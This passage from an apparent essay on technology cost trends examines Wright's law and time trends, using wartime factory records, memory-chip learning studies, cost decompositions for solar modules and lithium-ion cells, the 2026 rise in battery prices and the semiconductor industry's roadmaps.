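Because these forecasts depend on how much the world builds, they can't be fairly checked against a later price alone. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast uses the time-trend version of the approach and is simpler to check. It starts from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and continues the historical decline of about 10% a year, which gives about $0.30 in 2023. With the correction for runs of good and bad years, the one-standard-deviation range is roughly $0.15 to $0.62. An opinion article in pv magazine (2023) put the price in the summer of 2023 at $0.22, or about $0.17 in 2013 dollars.

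The price was within the forecast range, but this was an easy test because the top of the range is four times the bottom. The price was also well below the central forecast, and some of that difference could reflect thinner profit margins rather than cheaper production.

The error range of a longer forecast can be too wide to guide a decision. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost about 5 cents when they made the forecast, so solar could turn out far cheaper than that or twice as expensive.

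The alternatives have often done worse. Farmer and Lafond cite expert forecasts of US nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Experts have been too pessimistic about other energy technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, likewise finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. But those technologies matter so much partly because they became cheap, so a sample of them will contain more unexpectedly large cost declines than a sample chosen without hindsight.

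### Technologies missing from the tests

All of these datasets have selection bias. Alberth acknowledged that every technology in the sample had enjoyed at least some success. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear decline, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. They decided which to remove by looking at each complete series, which a forecaster partway through it could not have done. Their results therefore show how well a trend predicts the cost of a technology that keeps improving, but not how likely a new technology is to improve at all.

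This filter probably did not create the regularity. Nagy and colleagues found that costs were forecastable without applying it, even though they kept products such as refined sugar, whose long-run cost decline is doubtful. Farmer and Lafond also report that their main results changed little when they removed various parts of the data.

An earlier kind of selection is harder to correct for, because a technology enters the data only if somebody thought it worth tracking for a decade. A product that failed after three years leaves no series to test. Lafond and colleagues point out that their database comes from already published experience curves, and an analyst who finds no curve has less to publish. They think the 20% learning rate in early studies almost surely resulted from such selection. In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) cite a survey in which most learning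 rates lay between 5 and 40%, and add that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have rates near zero.

The sample is also lopsided, since 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which was then selling the experience curve to its clients. Those series end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the chemical industry's raw materials.

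Other large fields hardly appear in the data. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) counted just over 30 fields of technology with reliable measurements of improvement. Together, these fields cover less than 15% of US patents. They write that researchers have rarely if ever made such measurements over long periods in software and clinical medicine. Anyone who applies these error formulas to software has to assume that its costs behave like those of plastics, metals and computer hardware.

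## Wartime and factory evidence on whether production lowers costs

In most of the industries behind the forecast tests, production grew so steadily that nobody could separate its effect on cost from that of time. American arms production in the Second World War was much less steady. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and output later levelled off or fell as military needs changed.

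Economists call wartime production a natural experiment because the war changed how much was produced, much as an experimenter would. The number of tanks and bombers the government ordered depended largely on military need rather than on falling prices. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, quote a 1943 War Department review board: "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940 price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 there were three, with speed of delivery first, and price was not among them.

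Cost still mattered a little. The government may have favoured the cheaper of two similar planes, and a firm that performed well could expect more orders.

### Ford's armoured car

Ford began building the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and monthly output peaked at 400 that September. Output had dropped steeply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the labour hours needed per car kept falling. Those hours lie close to a straight line when plotted against experience on logarithmic scales, as Wright's law predicts.

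If the savings had come from high monthly output, hours per car should have risen when output fell. The M-20 case is good evidence against Goddard's rule, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale. It is weaker evidence against the idea that costs simply fall over time, because time passed as experience accumulated. To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need many products whose output rose and fell on different schedules.

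### Three sets of wartime records

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 from Ford's archives, mostly for motor vehicles. The second gives the full unit cost of 523 military products at two dates, one early and one late in the war. Its cost figures come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

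For unit costs and contract prices, the analysis also required an estimate of how much manufacturers had produced before the war. American factories built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the analysis assigned each aircraft model a starting experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output.

They then fitted one equation to the changes in cost:

change in log C = a + ω · (change in log n)

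The constant a is the monthly change in cost regardless of how much the factory has made. In the labour data, log hours per unit fell by an average of 0.066 a month while log experience grew by 0.201. The estimated learning exponent, ω, was −0.217, so experience accounts for 0.217 × 0.201, or 0.044, of the monthly fall. The other 0.022, a third of the total, is attributed to the time trend, a.

The table converts their estimates of ω into learning rates.

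| Data | Learning rate if experience is the only cause | Learning rate with a time trend included | Time trend's share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time thus mattered about equally, in "roughly similar proportions" according to the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). Monthly output made almost no difference once the equation included experience and time, which matches the M-20 result. The unit-cost figures imply that when a government places orders to lower costs, each doubling of experience saves 4%, compared with the 7% an ordinary learning curve would have predicted.

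The labour data are the strongest of the three. Adding a time trend barely changed most of the learning exponents that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated for individual products and plants, whereas it had greatly changed those in Nordhaus's peacetime data. The contract prices are the weakest, because the effect of experience disappeared when each branch had its own time trend, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. The split between experience and the time trend also depends on guesses about pre-war production, but the time trend's share stayed below about 70% under any guess that Lafond and his colleagues considered plausible.

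Individual products also differed widely from the average. The Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, paid rising prices during the war. Factories had made such goods in large quantities for years, so wartime orders added little to their experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that public orders are likely to cut costs only for products whose costs have fallen with experience in the past.

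The equation separates the effect of a product's own production history from everything else, but it does not identify what factories learned. Research that grew along with production would count as experience, and new machinery that arrived steadily would count as part of the time trend. In the labour data, the time trend alone accounts for a fall in hours of about 23% a year. That is far too fast for ordinary background progress, so the trend probably includes changes peculiar to wartime factories.

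### Machinery, methods and pressure

New equipment was one such change. Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the war, had long served as an example of learning by doing. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used archival figures on investment in the shipyards and found that including them changed the estimated learning rate. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, most of the gain in labour productivity turned out to come from additional equipment. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain at the expense of quality. A count of labour hours leaves out both the cost of the equipment and the loss of quality.

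Equipment explains much less at the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. Mishina found that 96% of the plant's wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942. Boeing had equipped the plant to make 75 bombers a month, yet it delivered 362 in March 1944. Greater skill among the workers does not explain the increase either. Experienced craftsmen had enlisted or become supervisors, and the plant reached peak output with recruits, most of whom had done factory work for only a year or two.

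Mishina credits the way managers organized the work. Templates and clearer instructions produced parts that fitted the first time, which saved hours of rework in assembly. Boeing also divided each airframe into more, smaller sections so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. The average time work in progress spent in the building fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944.

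Ford instead built its B-24 bombers at Willow Run, Michigan, with heavy, permanent tooling designed for large volumes from the start. Production started slowly, and the war ended before the plant reached full capacity. Mishina argues that such a plant improves only until it reaches the efficiency its engineers designed into it, whereas managers in Seattle could keep rearranging the work. If so, the learning rate depends partly on the tooling chosen before production begins.

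Mishina also tested whether cumulative output was the right measure of experience by comparing it with the plant's record monthly output, which rises only when the plant builds more in a month than it ever has. With both measures in the equation, cumulative output had no detectable effect. The decisive evidence came from the cutback at the end of the war, when labour per airframe rose from 15,316 hours in August 1944 to 21,357 in December, even though the total number of bombers built was still growing.

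This is a serious counterexample to Wright's law, but it comes from 40 months at one plant. Boeing was also converting the building to make the larger B-29, and Mishina concedes that the disruption could have hidden some continued learning. Hours on Ford's M-20 kept falling during a similar drop in output. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also report that Mishina's result does not hold across their data.

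A broader objection is that the military bought from plants it expected to deliver, so some of the apparent learning came from orders going to plants that were already productive. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) shows that aircraft production lines with more experience had already been more productive during the previous twelve months. This selection affects the aircraft series in the labour data more than the contract prices of whole branches, because the army could move an order from one bomber plant to another but could not replace tanks with bombers.

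To solve this problem, Ilzetzki predicted the demand on each production line from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or trainers. These totals followed military strategy. Fighter production boomed in 1940 and 1941, when Britain needed fighters, and demand for transport planes surged later, as ground operations expanded. A surge in bomber production elsewhere in the country therefore reflects the military's need for bombers rather than a particular plant's skill at making them.

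Measured this way, 1% more demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. This is strong evidence that more orders can raise productivity, but it is not direct evidence for Wright's law, because a jump in current output is almost indistinguishable from a jump in cumulative output in these data.

The gains were 60 to 100% larger in plants that were already using their machines and workers intensively. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with idle machines can fill a new order by running them for longer, while a plant at its limit has to find a better method. Within six months of a surge in demand, plants at their limit moved about a tenth of their production hours to outside feeder plants, while plants with spare capacity did not outsource more. Plants at their limit also appear to have adopted assembly-line methods more quickly.

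*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) fell by 3.7% a year in manufacturing overall between 1941 and 1944. This is compatible with rapid learning in wartime factories. A factory that switches from a familiar product to bombers starts with high costs, and it can improve quickly for years before it is as efficient as it was at making its old product.

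### Memory chips

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) provides the most direct test of a learning curve in Moore's own industry. It uses quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chip, from about four thousand bits of storage to sixteen million. The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% depending on the chip. People usually quoted 28% for the industry, a figure from a simple comparison of average prices and output between 1964 and 1975.

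The main source of savings was a higher yield, the share of finished chips that work. Early in a chip's production, as many as 90% could be defective, but with practice the failure rate could fall below 10%. If the cost of processing a batch stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* adds that these improvements came from deliberate efforts and did not follow automatically from making more chips.

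Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. In their model a firm with a larger share of the market charges a larger markup:

cost = price × (1 − s/e)

Here s is the firm's market share and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, which they set at 1.8. Cost means the expense of making one more chip, minus whatever the experience of making it will save later. Suppose a firm with no competitors sells a chip for $100. Its cost under the formula is $44. If nine rivals with the same cost then enter and all ten firms split the market equally, the price drops to $47. An analyst who used prices to measure costs would mistake that drop for learning, although the cost hasn't changed.

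Their estimates depend on this model of competition, and chip makers, unlike wartime factories, chose their output with prices in mind. To reduce that problem, one of the two estimation methods used outside influences such as exchange rates and computer production. The other, simpler method gave similar learning rates, but only it measured the knowledge spillovers between firms with any precision.

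On average, a chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as a chip of its own. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 90 million, its effective experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37 million chips, with 27 million of that coming from its rivals. The firm still learns over three times as much from making another chip itself as from a rival making one, so it has a strong incentive to produce. If the simplifying assumption behind these estimates is wrong, they probably overstate how much firms learn from each other.

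Irwin and Klenow found no clear difference between how much chip makers learned from domestic rivals and from foreign ones. That weakens the argument for subsidizing national chip makers to keep knowledge at home, since foreign competitors would learn from the subsidized production too. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread, but possible routes included engineers changing jobs, informal contacts, joint ventures and the industry's joint research.

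Much less knowledge passed from one generation of chip to the next. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations, and neither was among the latest two. One explanation Irwin and Klenow cite is that each new chip needs its own manufacturing process and photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern.

Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found by contrast that learning between generations was "pervasive" in EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. Both Gruber's study and Irwin and Klenow's found that firms learn from one another's production, and that it matters little whether the other firm is domestic or foreign. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same kind of chip as Irwin and Klenow's, found smaller learning effects after allowing for firms making several products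 at once. These effects were larger early in a chip's life, as one would expect if yields are the source.

The dispute over generations matters for Moore's law because improving yields can lower costs only so far. Yields cannot exceed 100%, so a factory at 90% can get at most 11% more working chips from each batch. To keep lowering the cost of storing a bit, the industry has to introduce new generations. If Irwin and Klenow are right, practice on old chips did little to make new ones cheaper to manufacture, and the long-run trend needs another explanation. Production could still have helped by paying for research on the next generation, which Irwin and Klenow did not test.

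### Factories and software

All these studies concern the cost of making another unit of a product. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that their results may not apply fully to modern products that go through a succession of designs, because wartime factories mostly built fixed designs. Software differs even more from wartime production. Another copy costs almost nothing from the first day and works as well as the original, so there is no assembly labour to save and no yield to raise.

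The remaining costs are those of writing and running the software. Writing it is closer to research than to production, but running it can resemble production, particularly for an AI model that must compute each answer anew. Engineers may find more waste to remove as they handle more requests, but a learning rate from aircraft or memory chips would give only a guess at the savings.

Ilzetzki's finding may apply more readily because it concerns how managers respond to a shortage. A company with too few computers to meet demand has a strong reason to get more work out of each one. The savings would then depend on how scarce computers were, and could slow once the company had plenty, no matter how many requests it had already handled.

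Spillovers could be larger in software than in chips, because a programmer can copy a better method without rebuilding a factory. An improvement may therefore reach competitors and later versions more easily than a gain in chip yield does. But savings that depend on the details of one program disappear when its successor replaces it. To tell which effect is larger, economists would need records of what suppliers spent to run their software during a period when use rose or fell for reasons unrelated to its cost.

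## Where the savings came from in batteries and solar panels

Researchers at MIT studied why solar panels and lithium-ion batteries got cheaper by working out what each part cost at different dates and how much each change saved. Both products are standard examples of the learning curve, yet the researchers attribute most of the savings to research and economies of scale, and only 7% in solar panels and 2% in batteries to learning by doing.

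### How to divide up a fall in cost

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, developed the method for solar modules, the finished panels that installers put on roofs. It has four steps:

1. Write the unit cost as an equation in physical quantities and prices.
2. Find the value of each variable at two dates.
3. Calculate how much of the fall in cost came from each variable.
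4. Decide whether research, economies of scale or learning by doing caused each change.

For a solar module, the equation is roughly

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

Yield is the share of output that works. The cost of silicon is the amount used times its price. Plant costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. The equation assumes that plant costs per module fall in proportion to K^(−0.27), where K is the number of modules a plant makes each year, so a plant ten times as large would have 46% lower plant costs per module.

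The third step is difficult because the changes multiply. Suppose a factory uses 10 units of a material at $5 each, and later needs only 5 units at $1 each. The cost falls from $50 to $5, a saving of $45. But halving the quantity alone would have saved $25, and the lower price alone would have saved $40, which adds up to $65. To avoid counting some savings twice, the method uses logarithms:

saving from one change = L · ln(f)

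L = (old cost − new cost) / ln(old cost / new cost)

Here f is the factor by which that change alone would have cut the cost. In the example L is 45 / ln(10), or 19.5. Halving the quantity accounts for 19.5 × ln(2), or $13.50, and the lower price accounts for 19.5 × ln(5), or $31.50, for a total of $45. When a variable affects several parts of the cost, as a module's efficiency does, the method adds up its savings across those parts.

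The fourth step depends on definitions. A change counts as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. It counts as learning by doing if it came gradually from routine manufacturing, and as economies of scale if it came from larger plants or bulk buying.

### Lithium-ion cells

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, applied the method to the 18650, a cylindrical cell slightly larger than an AA battery. They compared cells from 1995–2000 with cells from 2010–2015, using data from about 280 sources, many of them reports by people who had opened commercial cells and measured their contents. The estimated cost of making a cell fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage, in 2018 dollars.

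The largest part of the decline, 38%, came from higher charge density. By the early 2010s the materials in a cell of the same size could hold almost twice as much charge, which spread the cost of the can, the foils and the factory over more energy. Cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode) contributed 18%. Manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with less expensive metals, though changes in metal prices and better processing probably mattered too. Lower non-material costs, such as labour and equipment, contributed 14%, as the typical plant grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year.

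Ziegler and colleagues attribute about 54% of the decline in battery costs to research, 30% to economies of scale, 2% to learning by doing and 14% to other influences. More than nine-tenths of the research contribution came from chemistry and materials science. Ziegler told MIT News that research remained the largest source of savings after the batteries went on sale, though some analysts had expected it to matter less by then.

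The exact shares are less certain than the ranking. Ziegler and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in cathode prices came from research, so they assigned a third each to research, scale and other influences. Research still nearly always ranked first when they tried more extreme splits. The contribution of non-material costs is much less certain and could be from 1 to 26%.

The study also covers only one type of cell, designed to store as much energy as possible, and stops in 2015. Its cathode prices exclude lithium iron phosphate (LFP), now the cheapest common type of lithium battery. It may miss much of the early decline, because most of the data for the first period come from near 2000. The price averaged $2,140 per kilowatt-hour over that period but had fallen to $990 by 2000.

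### Solar modules before and after 2001

Kavlak and colleagues had data for three dates, so they could check whether the causes of the fall in cost changed over time. In 2015 dollars, a solar module cost about $29 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. The 1980 figure is rough because it averages estimates of $22 and $36.

Before 2001, the largest source of savings was efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% and accounted for 24% of the fall in cost. After 2001 it accounted for only 12%, and the main source was plant size, whose share of the savings rose from 8% to 36%. A typical plant could make 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. The share from cheaper silicon fell from 18% to 3%.

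The table groups these changes by broader cause. Its figures for the two shorter solar periods are sums of the contributions that Kavlak and colleagues report.

| Cause | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s | Solar modules, 1980–2001 | Solar modules, 2001–2012 | Solar modules, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 54% | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 30% | 19% | 46% | 22% |
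| Learning by doing | 2% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 14% | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The cost of a solar module fell by about 9% a year before 2001 and 11% a year afterwards. The line barely bends on a logarithmic chart, although research contributed three times as much as scale to the savings in the first period and about the same amount in the second.

The shares for the whole period understate the role of scale in the exponential trend, because they are shares of dollars saved, and $25 of the $28 saved per watt came before 2001. In percentage terms, which are what a logarithmic chart shows, about 40% of the decline came after 2001. Weighting the two periods accordingly attributes about 54% of the decline to research and about 30% to scale, almost the same as for batteries.

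Some of the savings in solar panels came from outside the solar industry, including from the chip industry, where Moore's law originated. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed chip makers' techniques for growing and slicing silicon crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that outside developments contributed at most 23% of the decline in panel costs.

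### A learning curve with little learning by doing

If learning by doing accounted for only 7% of the decline in solar costs, it alone would have cut costs by roughly 1.5% per doubling of production, compared with 20% on the usual learning curve. The curve still fits well because research and plant sizes grew along with production.

The 7% attributed to learning by doing depends on a narrow definition. Kavlak and colleagues mostly count improvements in yield, which rose from 75% in 1980 to 95% in 2012. If half the savings from larger wafers and from using less silicon also came from routine practice, learning by doing would contribute about 20%. Ziegler and colleagues note that the Japanese companies that made most of the early battery cells combined research closely with production. An idea that began with a worker on the factory floor would count as research if engineers tested it on a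 pilot line.

In the memory-chip factories that Irwin and Klenow studied, yields started very low with each new chip and improved with practice. If solar and battery factories went through similar cycles, comparing typical yields for mature products in 1980 and 2012 would miss most of this learning, because each new design starts the process again. But these gains would mainly restore the yield lost in switching designs, so they would not explain why modules in 2012 cost so much less than those in 1980.

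These results are compatible with the wartime evidence for learning by doing. Unlike wartime factories, solar and battery factories are highly automated, and their products kept changing. Two industries could therefore have the same 20% learning rate, one mostly because of practice and the other mostly because of research.

### Sales that pay for research

Defenders of the learning curve can accept all of this and still argue that production lowers costs. Companies build larger plants because they expect to sell more, and they pay for research out of what they earn. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) make this argument about electrolyzers in *The structure of technological learning*. They think manufacturers of one type, which needs platinum and iridium, are unlikely to find ways to use less of these metals unless that type is selling.

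Kavlak and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the decline in solar panel costs came from a growing market. They assumed that private companies were responsible for half of the savings from research, because public and private research budgets were of similar size. Adding that half to the savings from scale and learning by doing gives about 60% of the total decline, which they credit to policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. If none of the research savings were credited to private companies, the figure would still be roughly a third.

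I think 60% is too high an estimate of policy's effect, because it assumes that nobody would have bought panels, built larger plants or paid for private research without government support. It is more plausible as an estimate of the share of the savings that depended on having a market at all. The solar researcher Martin Green objects for a different reason in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), arguing that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Although the method can divide up the savings that occurred, it can't show which of them would have happened if history had gone differently.

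Even so, the argument about sales is a good reason not to treat research and production as competing explanations. It also implies that production affects costs less directly than Wright's law suggests. Extra orders lower costs through research only if companies earn enough from them to pay for research, choose to do so, and still have improvements to find. Some research also comes before sales. Basic research on lithium-ion batteries began years before the first commercial cells in 1991, and governments funded further work from the early 1990s.

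Lithium-ion batteries may have been unusually easy to make cheaper through research. Chemists could try many combinations of electrode materials, and manufacturers could often put a new material into an existing cell without redesigning the rest. This fits the model of McNerney and colleagues, in which technologies improve faster when changing one component affects few others. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not measured how much a battery's parts depend on one another. If they are right, a product whose sales grew as fast but whose parts were harder to change separately would probably get cheaper more slowly.

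### Why battery prices rose in 2026

Each year, the research firm BloombergNEF surveys the price of battery packs, the complete batteries that go into cars and storage systems. The average price fell from about $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). That is a decline of about 16% a year after inflation.

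On 1 December 2026 BloombergNEF reported an average lithium-ion battery pack price of $117 per kilowatt-hour, up 5% from $111 in 2025 (in 2026 dollars). This was only the second rise since the survey began in 2010 (Joule Post, *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh*, 2026). The first, in 2022, followed a jump in raw material costs. Packs still cost 92% less than in 2010 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026).

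BloombergNEF attributes the rise to strong demand for storage, more expensive materials, tax changes in China and tariffs in North America. The effects differed widely between markets:

| Market | 2026 price per kWh | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries for stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Packs for electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| All packs, China | $88 | +2% |
| All packs, North America | $145 | +16% |
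| All packs, Europe | $130 | −4% |

Storage battery prices rose the most because Chinese demand exceeded expectations and LFP cells ran short. *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) reported that large manufacturers were still raising storage cell prices in September. But the rise reversed only part of an unusually steep fall. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reported that storage prices fell 45% that year, and attributed this to excess factory capacity and intense competition. At $89, storage batteries still cost about a third less than in 2024, after inflation.

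Battery prices rose even though production did not shrink. BloombergNEF expected the world to install 45% more energy storage in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year 'growth surge' in 2026* (Colthorpe, 2026). Under Wright's law, that additional experience should have lowered costs, so the price rise shows that growing output doesn't guarantee cheaper batteries in any given year. A surge in demand raises prices when factories can't keep up.

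The rise does not show that manufacturers stopped improving. BloombergNEF's survey measures prices, which include tariffs and transport. Prices also fell in Europe, where buyers had access to cheap Chinese batteries and suppliers competed hard. But more expensive materials do raise production costs, and the survey can't show whether better designs and factories offset any of that increase. Finding out would require another cost equation, with data for 2025 and 2026.

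The earlier equation does show which savings are easiest to lose. Cheaper materials of all kinds accounted for 39% of the cost decline that Ziegler and colleagues studied. Part of that can reverse when metals become scarce, but manufacturers keep what they have learned about fitting more charge into a cell even if lithium becomes more expensive.

One bad year does not end an exponential trend. If the battery price had fallen by its usual 16% in 2026, it would have been about $93, so the actual price was 25% above trend. If battery prices are about as volatile as Farmer and Lafond found solar prices to be, that is roughly one and a half standard deviations above the forecast, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

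BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its research on the battery supply chain, says in Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that prices peaked early in 2026 and that such swings rarely alter the trend over five or ten years. However, BloombergNEF's previous forecast was too low. In December 2025 it expected a 3% fall to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025), but the actual price was about $114 in the same dollars.

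Taxes will also keep pushing prices up. China cut its tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will end it in January 2027, according to 陆 (2026), *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries took effect in September 2026 and will rise to 4% a year later. However, an executive at the energy company Envision told reporters that the price of lithium carbonate, an important raw material, had fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, enough to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%.

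### Did battery makers coordinate?

The battery industry shows some signs of the coordination that people credit for Moore's law. Governments have published cost targets with deadlines. The US Department of Energy aimed for $125 per kilowatt-hour by 2022, and a Chinese government plan from 2017 called for battery systems below one yuan per watt-hour (about $150 per kilowatt-hour at the time) by 2020. But a target coordinates an industry only if mining companies, equipment makers and cell makers plan their investments around it, and the existence of these targets is not evidence that they did.

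There is better evidence that suppliers invested ahead of demand. BloombergNEF found that Chinese factories had consistently produced more cells than the country's own cars and storage projects needed. Companies might build that much capacity because they trust a shared timetable, but they might also do it to take customers from each other or because the government supports them. The 45% fall in storage prices in 2025 and the shortage a year later suggest that nobody was matching supply to demand very closely. This is only weak evidence against coordination, since memory-chip makers have had severe gluts too.

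Rival companies have pooled some research. Since the early 1990s governments have funded work on lithium-ion batteries for vehicles and the electricity grid, often together with battery and car companies. The penalty for falling behind is harder to judge. Stoikou described competition in 2025 as "cut-throat", but 陆 reported no clear difference in price between the leading suppliers and the rest in a sample of Chinese storage tenders from that year. The ten largest suppliers had only 47% of the market.

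Chinese policy is a form of government coordination, and it has not always aimed at lower prices. The export rebate made Chinese batteries cheaper abroad, while its removal and the new consumption tax make them more expensive. Companies know the dates of these changes in advance and can plan for them, but the dates are not targets for when a better battery should be ready.

The solar industry has come closer to the chip industry's approach, with a regularly updated technology roadmap that was in its ninth edition by 2018, but it still failed to agree on the size of its products. 陆 reports that She Haifeng, a vice president of the solar manufacturer LONGi, told an industry meeting that repeated size changes over more than a decade had wasted investment in factories and caused trouble for customers. She Haifeng urged storage companies, which are moving to ever larger cells, to work together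 more closely. Solar panel prices still fell rapidly despite the poor coordination on sizes.

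## How the chip industry coordinated, and what it cost to keep the pace

Chip makers spent more than two decades agreeing in writing on what each new generation of chips should look like and when it should arrive, whereas solar manufacturers never settled on a common panel size. Other industries can reproduce Moore's law by copying this coordination only if it caused a good part of the trend, and the evidence that it did is mixed.

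### From a forecast to a timetable

By Moore's account, the chip industry did not coordinate around his forecast at first. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) quotes him on the 1975 revision: "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". In *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology*, Schlender (2002) asked him whether Intel had set out to live up to the law. Moore replied that it had not been the company's driving force in the beginning. He said Intel moved the technology as fast as made sense, ended up close to the curve anyway, and began deliberately pushing the pace only in the last few generations before the interview.

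Memory chips provided the industry's first timetable. From the mid-1970s, each new generation of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, stored four times as many bits as the last and arrived about three years later. Moore told Scientific American that this pattern greatly helped Japanese manufacturers, who "could multiply by four as well as any of us". Before that, the industry had seemed to move in more or less random directions, which did not suit companies that planned from the top down.

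According to Mollick, Japan's government also organized joint research among five electronics companies between 1976 and 1979, contributing about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. For the next chip, the 64-kilobit DRAM, most American firms tried new techniques that would also prepare them for the following generation, but ran into problems that delayed them. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

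Mollick argues that competition from foreign chipmakers set the pace. When only a few American firms could make a new chip, a delay at those firms postponed the whole generation. Once foreign rivals could supply the market, a company that was late lost its customers. Companies that tried overly ambitious new processes also lost customers, because those processes delayed their chips. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of DRAM chips doubled about every 26 months.

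This plausibly explains how an industry can keep a common pace without a written plan, but it relies heavily on evidence from one generation of chips. It also does not explain why the pace settled at 26 months rather than 18 or 40.

### How the roadmaps worked

The written plans were partly a response to Japan's success. In 1987, American chip makers formed a research consortium, Sematech, with government support. In the early 1990s it sponsored a national roadmap. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) describes the roadmap as an attempt to bring in new manufacturing technology faster and make American firms more competitive. But chip makers increasingly relied on suppliers around the world. In 1998 the American industry association joined with its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. By 2003, 936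 companies had links to its working groups.

A chip factory buys specialized machines and materials from many companies. A machine that prints finer lines is useless without a light-sensitive coating that can hold them and instruments that can inspect them. If the coating maker expects the next generation in 2001 and the machine maker expects it in 2003, one of them will spend its money two years too early. The roadmap gave them a common date, in roughly this way:

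1. The document listed future generations up to about 15 years ahead, with a year and a smallest feature size for each.
2. Working groups for fields such as lithography (the printing of circuit patterns), wiring and testing set out what each field had to deliver by then.
3. The tables marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers and researchers could see where to concentrate.
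4. The groups updated the figures in even years and rewrote the document in odd years.

The dates needed precise definitions. As Tuomi explains, a chip counted as in production only once the leading manufacturer was shipping it in volume and a second manufacturer had followed within three months. The one-gigabit memory chip was first demonstrated in 1997 and first sampled in 1999, and the 2001 roadmap projected volume production in 2003. Suppliers therefore had about six years between the first demonstration and large orders.

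The roadmap was not binding. A disclaimer described it as a technology assessment that did not take into account the commercial prospects of particular products. Companies could beat its dates, and Moore said in 1997 that each of them tried to, so the published pace was as much a minimum as a target.

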